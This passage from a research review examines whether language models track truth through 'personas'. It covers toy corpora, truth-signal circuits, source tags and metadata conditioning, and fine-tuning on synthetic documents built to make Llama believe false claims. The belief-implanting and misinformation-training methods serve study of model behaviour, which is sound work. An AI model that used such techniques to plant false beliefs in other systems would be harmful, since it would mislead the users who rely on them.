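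A further experiment increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. The correct answer's share of the probability rose from 56% to 72% when compared with only the one wrong answer in the corpus, but fell from 56% to 51% when compared with all the answers the rule could have produced. Krestnikov has therefore withdrawn the claim that a more complicated false rule gives truth a greater advantage.

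Whether a model can predict the error does seem to matter. Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on problems whose wrong answers differed from the right product by some offset. The right answer's share was 55 to 57% when the offset was random, and 43 to 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the offset. In a model with 474 million parameters, the right answer still had 65% of the probability when compared only with the particular wrong answer that the corpus used, so the low overall share doesn't mean that the models preferred the false system. It may mean that the model had learned the arithmetic less well.

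The contrast between random and consistent errors is clearest when falsehoods are in the majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the truth a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from matching frequencies. When the majority followed a consistent false rule, as popular myths roughly do, a smaller model favored the majority answer. Any natural advantage of truth is therefore weakest on questions about popular myths, which are the ones the persona hypothesis is meant to explain.

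### Sources that are reliable only on some subjects

The remaining limitation Joshi and colleagues name is that their truthful agents agree on almost everything. Real experts know some subjects well and may repeat myths about others. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated experts of this kind in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They took a network of facts from the public database Wikidata and gave its people and places fictional names. Each expert knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on paragraphs by these experts. Although GPT-2 was already pretrained, it can't have learned facts about fictional people during pretraining.

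When experts made independent errors, the model could do far better than any of them. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, it answered more than 80% of questions correctly if it always took the most probable answer. When it instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The frequency of each answer in the corpus is enough to explain both results. Most statements about a typical fact were false, but the errors varied, so the correct answer was still the most common one.

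The most frequent answer would be wrong if most people shared the same mistake. Abreu and colleagues therefore also varied how much experts kept to subjects they knew. An expert who was right about a subject with probability s wrote down a given fact about it with probability αs + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts never wrote about subjects they always got wrong, while at α = 0 they would have written about every subject equally often. The researchers tried values of α from 0.8 to 1, with experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy increased with α, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect.

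How much this helps against a popular myth depends heavily on α. Suppose one expert in 100 knows a fact and the other 99 all believe the same myth about it. At α = 1, only the expert writes about the subject, so the training data contains only the truth. At α = 0.8, each of the others writes about it a fifth as often as the expert does, so there are about 20 statements of the myth for each true one. Even at α = 0.98, the myth is twice as common as the truth. Specialisation can protect a model from a myth only if the people who believe it rarely mention it, but people often mention the myths in TruthfulQA.

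These experts resemble the agents in the unclustered arithmetic corpus, who were each truthful on different operators. The two experiments' results seem to conflict on whether a model can learn the truth from such sources because the experiments measured different things. Joshi's group measured what a model predicted a particular agent would say, while Abreu and colleagues measured its answers to questions that named no speaker. A model can learn many true answers without any general concept of a reliable source, as long as the true answer is the most common one on each subject. It needs something like a persona when a false answer is more common than the true one, as it would be for the fourth operator in the clustered arithmetic corpus if the labels were exchanged.

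## How a truth signal can form without cues of style or source

Every line of the arithmetic corpus named its agent, and Joshi and colleagues think that models trained on web text rely partly on style. Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether a model could form a truth signal without either cue. In their toy corpus, the only sign that a text is reliable is that its statements so far are true.

The truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements in ordinary text tend to appear together, and so do false ones. If a page contains the claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model that recognises this as false can raise the probability it gives to a later claim that the Earth is flat. This hypothesis resembles the persona hypothesis but is simpler, because it doesn't involve agents or writing styles.

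### A corpus with one hidden bit

Each training example is a sequence of four tokens:

x y x′ y′

The tokens x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality". The tokens y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Every subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). For each sequence, the researchers draw a bit T, hidden from the model, which is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. If T is 1, both attributes are correct. If T is 0, they pick both attributes at random from the full set.

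T has the same role as λ in the persona model. When T is 1, the persona always states the truth, and when T is 0, it picks one of 512 attributes at random, so it is right one time in 512 on average. A single statement is therefore close to conclusive. If the attribute is wrong, T must be 0. If it is right, the odds that T is 1 are multiplied by 512, compared with 4.5 for a true statement in the earlier invented example.

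A model can use this evidence only if it has learned whether y is the right attribute for x. It could use stylistic cues, such as a formal tone, to identify a passage as reliable even if it has learned nothing about the subject, but a signal based on co-occurrence can form only where it has learned some of the facts. Researchers could distinguish the two kinds of signal by testing whether a model has a truth signal for passages about subjects absent from its training data.

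### What the bit is worth

Inferring T helps the model predict the last token. Suppose the model has learned all the facts. If it also knows T, it can predict y′ with certainty when T is 1, and when T is 0 it has to guess, which costs log₂ 512 = 9 bits of loss. (One bit is the cost of giving the actual token half the probability.) If the model ignores T, it has to hedge by giving the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and dividing the rest among the others. When there are many attributes, Ravfogel and colleagues show that this hedging adds an average loss of

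H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain T is before the model has seen anything.

| Share of true sequences (ρ) | Loss saved by inferring T, in bits per sequence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 |

At a ρ of 0.99, hedging adds only 0.014 bits of loss on a true sequence but 6.6 bits on a false one, because the model gives the random attribute a hundredth of its correct probability. False sequences make up 1% of the corpus but account for about four fifths of the loss that the model can avoid by representing truth.

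### How the network detects a mismatch

Representing T lowers the loss, but that doesn't explain how a network could compute T. Ravfogel and colleagues studied this in a simplified transformer with one attention layer, small enough that they could read its weights directly. Each token has its own coordinate in the network's vectors. At each position, the layer averages the contributions of all tokens so far and adds the result to the current token's vector. Training adjusts only the matrix that determines these contributions.

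After training, a subject contributed a negative copy of itself and a positive entry for its correct attribute. An attribute did the reverse, contributing a positive entry for the subject it belongs to and a negative entry for itself. If all these entries have a strength of 1, the contributions add up as follows:

| First two tokens | From the subject | From the attribute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
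| France, Paris | −France + Paris | +France − Paris | 0 |
| France, Rome | −France + Paris | +Italy − Rome | −France + Paris + Italy − Rome |

The network retrieves the attribute predicted from the subject and subtracts the one in the input. When the two match, the entries cancel completely if their strengths are equal. A mismatch leaves four entries and a longer vector. Whatever the strengths, the squared length is smaller for a true pair by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, where α₁ and α₂ are the strengths of the two subject entries and β₁ and β₂ are those of the two attribute entries.

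A linear probe can't detect this difference yet. At this stage, the vector is the sum of one part that depends on the subject and another that depends on the attribute, so a probe's score is also a sum of two such parts. The scores for France–Paris and Italy–Rome therefore have the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, which means no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

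Normalization solves the problem. Transformers regularly rescale their vectors to a standard length, and this network does so by dividing each vector by its own length. The vector is shorter after a true pair, so the division leaves its other entries larger. One of these entries marks the token's position, and before normalization it is 1 in every sequence. If all the strengths are 1 and the positions themselves contribute nothing, it becomes 0.71 at the second token of a true pair and 0.58 at the second token of a false pair. A probe that reads only this entry can separate true pairs from false ones perfectly. The researchers prove that a network with this structure has a linear truth signal at that token with normalization but not without it.

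The same rescaling affects the next prediction. After a true pair, the next subject's correct attribute gets a higher score, so the network predicts it with more confidence. After a false pair, the first subject's correct attribute has the same score as the next subject's correct attribute. If the sequence begins "France, Rome" and the network must then predict Churchill's nationality, "Paris" ties with "British" for the highest score and the probability spreads out. The best prediction after a false pair would give every attribute the same probability, so the network only approximates it.

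The truth signal in this network is a confidence setting. The network stores one answer to each question, and the signal determines how strongly to favour it. The circuit doesn't represent a second, false answer that the network could give instead, whereas the arithmetic model seemed to represent one.

### Memorization first, truth later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer network with all its parameters trainable, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a ρ of 0.99. It learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, it had memorized the facts and gave the correct attribute a probability of nearly 1, even in false sequences, where that prediction was almost always wrong. A linear probe could not separate true sequences from false ones until about 7,500 batches, or nearly a million sequences, when it suddenly became able to. At roughly the same time, the network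 stopped giving correct attributes a high probability in false sequences. As in the simpler network, probes worked only on activations after normalization.

The network learns the facts before it learns to infer T because it can't detect a mismatch with the facts until it has learned them. With these settings, learning the facts also reduces the loss by almost 9 bits on each final attribute, while inferring T reduces it by 0.08 bits.

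Raising the share of true sequences delayed the second phase, which still occurred when only one sequence in 1,000 was false but never occurred when all were true. This is consistent with the claim that the training data must contain both truthful and untruthful text.

The simplified network developed a truth signal even when trained only on true sequences. Its attention was fixed, so it had to process the first pair even if that wasn't useful, and the cancelling entries formed as a by-product of learning to recall facts. When a network with learned attention is trained only on true text, it learns to ignore the first pair because that pair is irrelevant to the second. False text may therefore matter because it makes earlier statements worth attending to.

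A stronger test of the hypothesis would use a corpus with just as many false statements but no tendency for them to appear together. The paper reports no such control. The two statements share a value of T in all its synthetic corpora, so the results show that co-occurrence is enough for a truth signal to form in a trainable network, but not that it is necessary.

### From tokens to sentences

Ravfogel and colleagues then replaced the invented tokens with English from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, such as which language a person speaks or where someone works. They made false versions by swapping in another attribute of the same kind, then joined statements in pairs that were both true or both false. They trained small but otherwise standard transformers on these pairs, again with 99% of them true.

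The networks again memorized the facts quickly, then developed a linear truth signal and became less certain on false pairs. For statements about where people work, a probe on the final layer eventually separated true from false almost perfectly.

However, each network was trained on only one kind of fact, so a network trained on workplaces never had to connect a false statement about someone's job with one about a capital city. Whether a network would learn such connections is the central question for the persona hypothesis, but Ravfogel and colleagues leave it for later work.

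### What false sentences do to Llama-3-8B

A pretrained model is a harder test, because nobody arranged its training text in pairs. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak, and measured the probability it assigned to the correct language in the last sentence. That probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

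The researchers also tried to reverse the effect by steering the model, adding three times the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model predicts. But they derived the direction from the same kind of fact they tested it on. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) raises the possibility that directions which encode truth across many subjects do not affect whether a model's output is true.

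The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts both results, but they could have other explanations. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models prompts with correct or incorrect worked examples and read off the predictions forming at each layer. The two kinds of prompt had similar effects in early layers, but past a certain layer, accuracy after incorrect examples fell progressively. Some attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, seemed to cause part of this decline by copying false information from the examples. Disabling these heads reduced the decline.

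Simple copying probably can't explain the whole effect in Llama. The true sentences also mention languages, which are often wrong for the next person, so copying the last language mentioned would cause errors in both conditions. A more likely alternative is that Llama learns that names and languages don't match in this particular list, which it could do without inferring anything about the writer's general reliability. The experiment can't separate this explanation from a general inference about the writer, because every sentence was about the same kind of fact. Putting false sentences about chemistry or geography before the question about languages would separate the two.

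*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tested four models with three kinds of probe and found that even context irrelevant to a sentence's truth noticeably moved the sentence along the probes' truth directions. This would be expected if models treat unrelated statements as evidence of reliability, but imperfect probes could also cause it. When the researchers moved a premise along such a direction, related conclusions partly moved with it, though this may only mean that the model inferred them from the premise.

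*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) placed ten question-and-answer pairs of varying truthfulness before a new question. GPT-4 became much less consistent after untruthful pairs, although its average truthfulness hardly changed. With many untruthful examples, GPT-4's truthfulness shifted to match the context, while the other models' truthfulness stayed about the same. Sensitivity to earlier falsehoods may therefore depend on the model and on how researchers measure it.

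### The two phases in a larger model

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained mostly on web text. Its developer, EleutherAI, released copies saved throughout training. The researchers gave each copy groups of four CounterFact statements in which the first three were all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the fourth statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe distinguished true earlier statements from false ones. The probe's score is an AUROC, for which chance is 0.5.

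| Training step | Correct completions | Added uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The researchers think this resembles the toy model, with a jump in memorization followed by a slower rise in the truth signal. The figures only partly support this. By step 3,000, the uncertainty added by false context had reached 42% of its final value, while correct completions had reached only 28% of theirs, so the truth signal was not lagging behind memorization at that point.

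The researchers suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts. Each fact might go through both phases at its own time, and averaging across facts would hide this. Following individual facts through training would show whether that is right. The signal may also grow unevenly, since *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch during training between tracking what is true and what merely sounds true.

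Ravfogel and colleagues did not find the same circuit in Pythia. The truth signal there builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no sign that normalization creates it. They present their circuit as one way a truth signal can arise, probably not the only one. The more useful result for the persona hypothesis is that a model can have a truth signal without any cue to who is writing. Finding such a signal in a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model has grouped its sources.

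### Do false claims cluster in real text?

The argument about loss applies to real models only if true and false statements cluster in their training text. Ravfogel and colleagues checked this using *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset in which each of 112,276 events across 4,480 documents has a label for whether it happened. They used the 2,913 documents in the training portion and kept only the events with a label of certain, treating those that certainly happened as true and those that certainly did not as false.

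About 2.1% of the events were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same document would both be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. They were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice as often. The share of certain-false events also varied 23% more between documents than it would by chance. A statistical test showed that this clustering is almost certainly not due to chance.

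However, the label marks events that did not happen according to the text, not false claims. One example in the dataset's instructions is a sentence about a driver who braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is certain-false because the driver did not stop, but the sentence itself may be accurate. The annotators had to judge each event from the text alone, so they could not have identified a false claim. The measurement therefore shows that mentions of events that didn't happen tend to occur together.

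There are ordinary reasons for this clustering. The documents are the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles, not news articles as Ravfogel's group describes them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) chose the articles for *MAVEN* because they describe major events. About a third cover military conflicts, and others cover hurricanes or concert tours. An article on a failed attack or a cancelled tour will mention several things that did not happen. The annotation rules may have added to the clustering, because one rule required annotators to give an event that did not happen and its preconditions the same label.

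Even taken at face value, the clustering is weak. After one certain-false event, the chance that another event in the same document is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%, compared with almost 100% in the toy corpus. By a rough calculation from these figures, knowing one earlier label gives about 0.0003 bits of information about a later one, some 500 times less than if all the labels in a document agreed. A long document contains many such labels, so the total could still matter, but the toy corpus greatly exaggerates the incentive to track truth.

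The hypothesis is still plausible, since some writers are more careful than others and false claims are probably not spread evenly over the web. To measure how much false claims cluster, researchers would have to fact-check several claims on each page in a large sample of web pages. They would also have to allow for topic, since false claims might cluster because people are wrong about vaccines more often than about capital cities. No one appears to have published such a measurement.

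### Random errors and popular myths

In the toy corpus, "true" means only "most frequent", as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. When 99% of sequences are true, each subject appears with its correct attribute about 50,000 times as often as with any particular wrong one, so only the correct attribute is worth memorizing.

Popular myths resemble a consistent false rule more than random errors. Krestnikov created an extreme case by making consistent substitutions in Wikipedia paragraphs, such as replacing France with Japan and Paris with Tokyo. Small transformers trained on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs showed no preference for the originals, giving them the higher probability in 46 to 49% of comparisons. Neither frequency nor predictability could distinguish the originals, because both versions were equally common and the consistent substitutions made the altered text predictable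 too.

When a myth is more common than the truth, the toy circuit would produce the opposite signal. The network would memorize the myth as the expected attribute, so a correct statement would register as a mismatch. The network would treat a page that corrected three popular myths like a page with three false statements, and would become less confident about everything that followed.

The circuit would also become more confident in whatever answer it had memorized, even a myth, after several true statements about other subjects. The persona hypothesis predicts that these statements would make the myth less likely, because reliable writers rarely repeat it. A larger network might learn both answers and use the truth signal to choose between them, in which case the two hypotheses would make the same prediction. The experiments with random errors can't show whether a larger network would do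 this.

Putting 20 true answers in a prompt made Alpaca more truthful about popular myths. A habit of debunking would explain this, but a simple confidence setting would not. A test that better distinguishes the two would put uncontroversial truths before a question about a myth and measure whether the model becomes more or less likely to repeat the myth.

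## How cues about the source affect what a model learns as fact

A cue about the source can affect a language model at two times. One is when the model answers a question, because the cue can change which kind of writer the model imitates. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that a few Reddit-like sentences could push a model trained on Wikipedia and Reddit into a "Reddit mode".

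Cues about the source can also matter during training. Suppose a model trains on a forum post that gives the wrong birthplace for a new senator. It might learn only that forum users write this, and repeat it only when continuing a forum. Or it might learn the birthplace as a fact and give it to anyone who asks. The persona hypothesis describes how a model chooses which writer to imitate, and leaves open how it absorbs claims. But the hypothesis works best if models keep unreliable claims separate from what they learn as fact, because a truthful persona would be of little use if it had absorbed everything the untruthful one wrote.

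### Conflicting biographies in different styles

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested whether a text's style affects what a model learns from it. They invented 1,000 people and gave each one two different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, degree subjects and employers. One set of details appeared in five biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other set in five biographies in another style, such as a novel's.

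The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on both versions. They then gave it pairs of short, plain statements, one from each version, and counted how often it assigned a higher probability to the one from a given style. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Version preferred | All details | Birth date | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper over novel | 63.9% | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Scientific report over novel | 61.8% | 75.5% | 60.2% |
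| Newspaper over social media | 60.7% | 77.6% | 52.5% |
| Scientific report over social media | 59.1% | 76.0% | 54.3% |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5% | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The model showed no clear preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between social media and novels. Much of the average effect comes from birth dates. Without them, the preference for good spelling falls to about 56%.

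The model might adopt a newspaper's voice at test time simply because plain test statements resemble newspapers more than novels. To check this, Li and colleagues rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. Newspapers still beat novels, by 64.8%, but the score for birth dates fell from 80% to 57%, while that for degree subjects rose from 64% to 84%. The average is stable, but the preference on any one detail depends heavily on the test's wording.

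The preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size in the Pythia family and reached 77% in Pythia-6.9B. Two Chinese models trained on Chinese biographies showed the same preference, at 57% and 60%.

These preferences may have less to do with credibility than with how easy the text is to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, with no conflicting claims, it learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports and ended up more accurate. Their novel-style example begins "Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803", and their misspelled one contains "hiyer edukashun". A model could learn less from such sentences just because they are unusual.

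### Invented newspapers with a track record

To find out where the preferences come from, the same researchers used invented newspapers, which had no history, as source cues. Biographies now began with "According to" and the name of a newspaper from group A or group B. For some people, the two groups gave conflicting details, and extra biographies with no named source supported one group or the other. For the remaining people, each group supplied one biography, and nothing settled the conflict. If the model favoured group A's version of these people, the likely reason was that group A had agreed with the extra biographies about other people.

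When equal numbers of extra biographies supported each group, the score stayed near 50%. As a larger share of them supported group A, the model increasingly preferred group A's version of the unsettled facts about other people too. It showed similar preferences even when every biography cited the same newspaper and the only cue was whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

Newspapers from the same group were also close together in the model's activations, as long as the name came at the start of the biography. This resembles the grouping of sources that Joshi and colleagues propose. But the people in the biographies were invented, so no version was true, and the model had grouped the newspapers by how well they agreed with the rest of the data.

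Li and colleagues then used extra biographies to try to change the preference for newspapers over novels. When the two styles had equal support, the preference disappeared. When nine extra biographies supported the novel's version for every one that supported the newspaper's, the model also preferred the novel's version for people whose facts remained unsettled.

Ease of learning can't explain this reversal. It could still explain part of the original preference, because the additional training may have made novel-style sentences easier for the model to learn from. The researchers also ran these experiments only in fine-tuning, not in pretraining. The preference for formal writing could therefore plausibly come from agreement with other text, but this has not been established.

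### Tags that mark reliable definitions

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (ICML 2024), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues removed style as a cue in their experiment. They say a model has internalized a statement if it treats the statement as true when answering related questions. For example, a model that had internalized "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to visit the tower to go to Rome.

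Their experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, then fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about them. One answer might state that xyz was a queen.
2. In the same stage of training, separate examples defined the aliases. Each definition started with one of two random strings, or tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, such as one that linked xyz to Cleopatra. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. One might link abc to Socrates although the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.
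3. They trained the model further on definitions of new aliases, using both tags but no questions or answers.
4. They asked the model about the new aliases.

The model answered questions about new aliases correctly more often when their definitions had the reliable tag. The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B and 20 random seeds, each with different tags and aliases. The effect was small but statistically clear. Across Pythia models of different sizes, it became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in GPT-Neo, Llama-2-7B and T5-3B.

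The training loss was essentially the same for definitions with either tag, so the model had learned to predict both kinds equally well, but it made less use of those with the unreliable tag. This is good evidence that learning to predict a text and absorbing its claims are separate.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also included new definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. If the first stage had only taught the model to discount the unreliable tag, it should have done about equally well with the new and reliable tags. When the researchers combined both stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one, so the order of training seems to matter.

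A model could produce the main effect by storing every definition with its source and ignoring the unreliable ones when it answers, which is closer to what the persona hypothesis describes. The researchers tested this with linear probes on the activations for questions about the aliases. In the standard format, the probes could not recover which tag an alias's definition had carried, which makes this explanation unlikely. But the probes could recover the tag when the alias came before it, and the effect occurred in that format too, so both mechanisms may be possible.

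Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage changes how later training works. After that stage, training on a definition with the reliable tag moved the model's parameters in a direction more similar to that of training on the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also helped the model answer the questions. They could not establish why this happens.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets the finding as an inference about a hidden cause, the reliability of the source. The persona hypothesis explains truthfulness in the same way. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in an image classifier, where the tag was a pattern of pixels above a grid of handwritten digits, so it is not specific to sources of text. It may be a general property of how neural networks learn that a persona could make use of.

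### Pretraining with the web address attached

Both of these studies used short, artificial texts. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) added a real source cue to pretraining in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the domain name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before the text. They left out the domain names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

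A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens had the same average score on ten benchmarks as a standard model trained on 240 billion. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for a standard model trained on the same amount of text and 37.8% for the one trained on 240 billion tokens. The difference between the two models trained on 160 billion tokens is about 27 questions, and each model was trained only once, so it could be due to chance.

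The addresses also let users choose what kind of source the model imitated. Without any address or worked examples, the model answered 54.7% of a set of commonsense questions correctly. Adding the address of the trivia website Fact Monster before the question raised this to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content, lowered it to 53.6%. This is some of the clearest evidence that naming a source can help a base model. However, the questions did not target popular myths, and the trivia site may have helped because its pages look like a quiz. Addresses made almost no difference to the standard model, whose training documents were not preceded by them.

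Faster learning did not depend on the real addresses. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was the same, so it was enough to mark which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model worked nearly as well. The researchers suggest that the model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, or may simply organise what it learns better, without distinguishing good groups from bad. Only the first explanation would support the view that source cues determine which claims a model absorbs.

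Later work found that the labels have to be specific. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match standard training on 100 billion, but quality scores and broad topic labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores do help, but only if they are fine-grained.

These results may not count against the persona hypothesis, even though a label dividing the web into reliable and unreliable sources would be about as coarse as possible. A label speeds up learning only if it contains information the model lacks, and a model that could already infer a page's reliability from its text would gain little from the label. Broad labels can also be useful for choosing the voice a model writes in. Castillo and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which labelling segments of pretraining text as good or bad reduced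 undesirable output without harming performance on other tasks.

Source labels are now used beyond research models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model whose pretraining documents followed a line giving their content type, language, domain and source. The labels may have a drawback, since Higuchi and colleagues found that models trained with them can be worse at inferring the source from a short text without labels. The results of Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. Their model that saw web addresses throughout training averaged 50.3% when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for the standard model, so they left the addresses out of the last part of training.

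### Training on documents that call themselves false

A statement that a document is false is about as clear as a source cue can be. If such cues determined what models learn as fact, training on a document labeled false should do little harm.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model. For each false claim, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible false accounts of recent events to egregious errors, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After ordinary training, the model usually stated the false claim when asked. It also used all but the most egregious claims in other tasks, such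 as writing software for an oven.

In one variation, every document began with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the warning also identified the false parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims, but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The model could understand the warnings, because it easily recognised the documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy.

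Other cues also had little effect. It made no difference whether the claims were attributed to well-known institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. It mattered more that the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, but source cues may have a large effect when conflicting claims are about equally common and little effect when the data supports only one claim. The biographies included two versions of each person in equal numbers, so a slight advantage for one style could determine which version the model learned. In the fine-tuning data of Slocum and colleagues, thousands of documents made the same claim and none contradicted it.

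One variation did stop the model from absorbing the claims. The researchers used conversations instead of documents, and began each one with an instruction in which they described the claims, said they were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the claims. They suggest that training changed a role-playing persona but not the model's usual truthful character.

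A simpler explanation weakens this as evidence that personas keep claims apart. The instruction already contained the false claims, so the model could produce the right replies by copying from it, with little need to store anything in its parameters. The researchers also put a summary of the claims and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents. That reduced absorption but did not fully prevent it, so having the claims in the context can't be the whole explanation unless the summaries left too much out. A better control would give the same description at the start of each conversation but present it as true. If the model still failed to absorb the claims, copying would be the likely reason.

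The tag experiment showed a milder version of the same failure, in which even a plain "not" only partly affected what the model learned. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not" as their tags and skipped the first stage, questions about names showed that the model absorbed the "is" definitions better. Questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived, showed no such difference.

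Models can also recognise a bad source in a prompt without acting on it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers told models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable. Every model failed more than 35% of the time, and most repeated the untrustworthy information almost every time. They did much better when they had to choose between two contradictory sources, so they could evidently tell good sources from bad.

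These failures count against a strong version of the persona hypothesis, in which a model stores claims from unreliable text separately, where they can't affect its answers as a truthful character. They also weaken the rival idea that models learn what is false mainly from fact-checkers' verdicts, since a verdict attached to a false claim may not stop the model from learning the claim as fact. But a fact-checking article usually gives the correct answer too, and the model may learn from that.

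A weaker form of the hypothesis is still possible, in which a model learns both the myth and the truth and its persona determines which one it states. This is enough to explain why fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers changed its answers to unrelated questions, but it requires the truth to have been in the training text too. The model in these experiments had presumably learned the usual temperature for baking cakes during pretraining, yet it gave the wrong one in its ordinary Assistant persona. A truthful persona evidently does not guarantee a true answer after heavy training on a falsehood. Pretraining may be less vulnerable, since it rarely contains 40,000 documents in a row about one claim.

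### How deeply a model absorbs a claim

A model can learn a claim to different degrees. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on simple false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. The models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8 to 100% of the time.

In a follow-up game, a fixed rule picked a capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers about whether the capital was in a given group of four cities. Training on false statements raised the share of games in which the rule picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The models had learned to prefer the false sentence but mostly did not use it as a fact.

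Li and colleagues also measured preferences by comparing the probabilities of short statements, so newspaper style may have made their models more likely to prefer a sentence without making them more likely to rely on the claim. The variety of the training text may also affect how widely a model applies a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of one description were enough to change a model's direct answers, but that more varied documents made the model much more likely to use the claim elsewhere.

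In a more realistic case, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The claim that there had been arson arrests was stated as fact in 15 of 36 answers from these models, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some answers repeated the story without the number. Correcting the text therefore seems to work better than adding a warning label, although no single experiment here has compared the two.

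Training on falsehoods can also have wider effects. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures the probability a model gives to something being real. For the original model, the average was 0.94 higher for real things than for invented ones. After training on documents that confidently described something that did not exist, the gap fell to 0.62. The model remained confident about real things and still recognised well-known fiction as fiction, but it gave invented things an average probability of 0.34.

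### When the majority is wrong

The persona hypothesis faces a difficulty if models learn which sources to favour from how well those sources agree with other text. Most text about a popular myth is wrong, so a reliable source will disagree with it.

Agreement can still stand in for truth if a source earns its reputation mostly on other subjects. Suppose that a careful source is right about 95% of ordinary facts and 80% of questions about popular myths, while a careless source is right about 80% and 20%. Most of the text is right about the ordinary facts and wrong about the myths. With these invented numbers, the sources agree with the majority this often:

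| Share of claims that concern popular myths | Careful source | Careless source |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 10% | 87.5% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 80% |

If myths make up less than a fifth of the claims, the careful source agrees with the majority more often and so earns the better reputation. A model could then favour the careful source even on the myths. Above a fifth, the careless source would agree with the majority more often.

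The calculation works only if the model uses a source's reliability on one subject to judge it on others. A model that judged sources on vaccines only by what they said about vaccines, for example, might be trained on so many myths that it favoured the wrong sources. Smaller clusters of truthful agents offer less protection against a subject full of popular errors. Agreement also fails to identify reliable sources if unreliable ones copy ordinary facts correctly, because their records would then look equally good.

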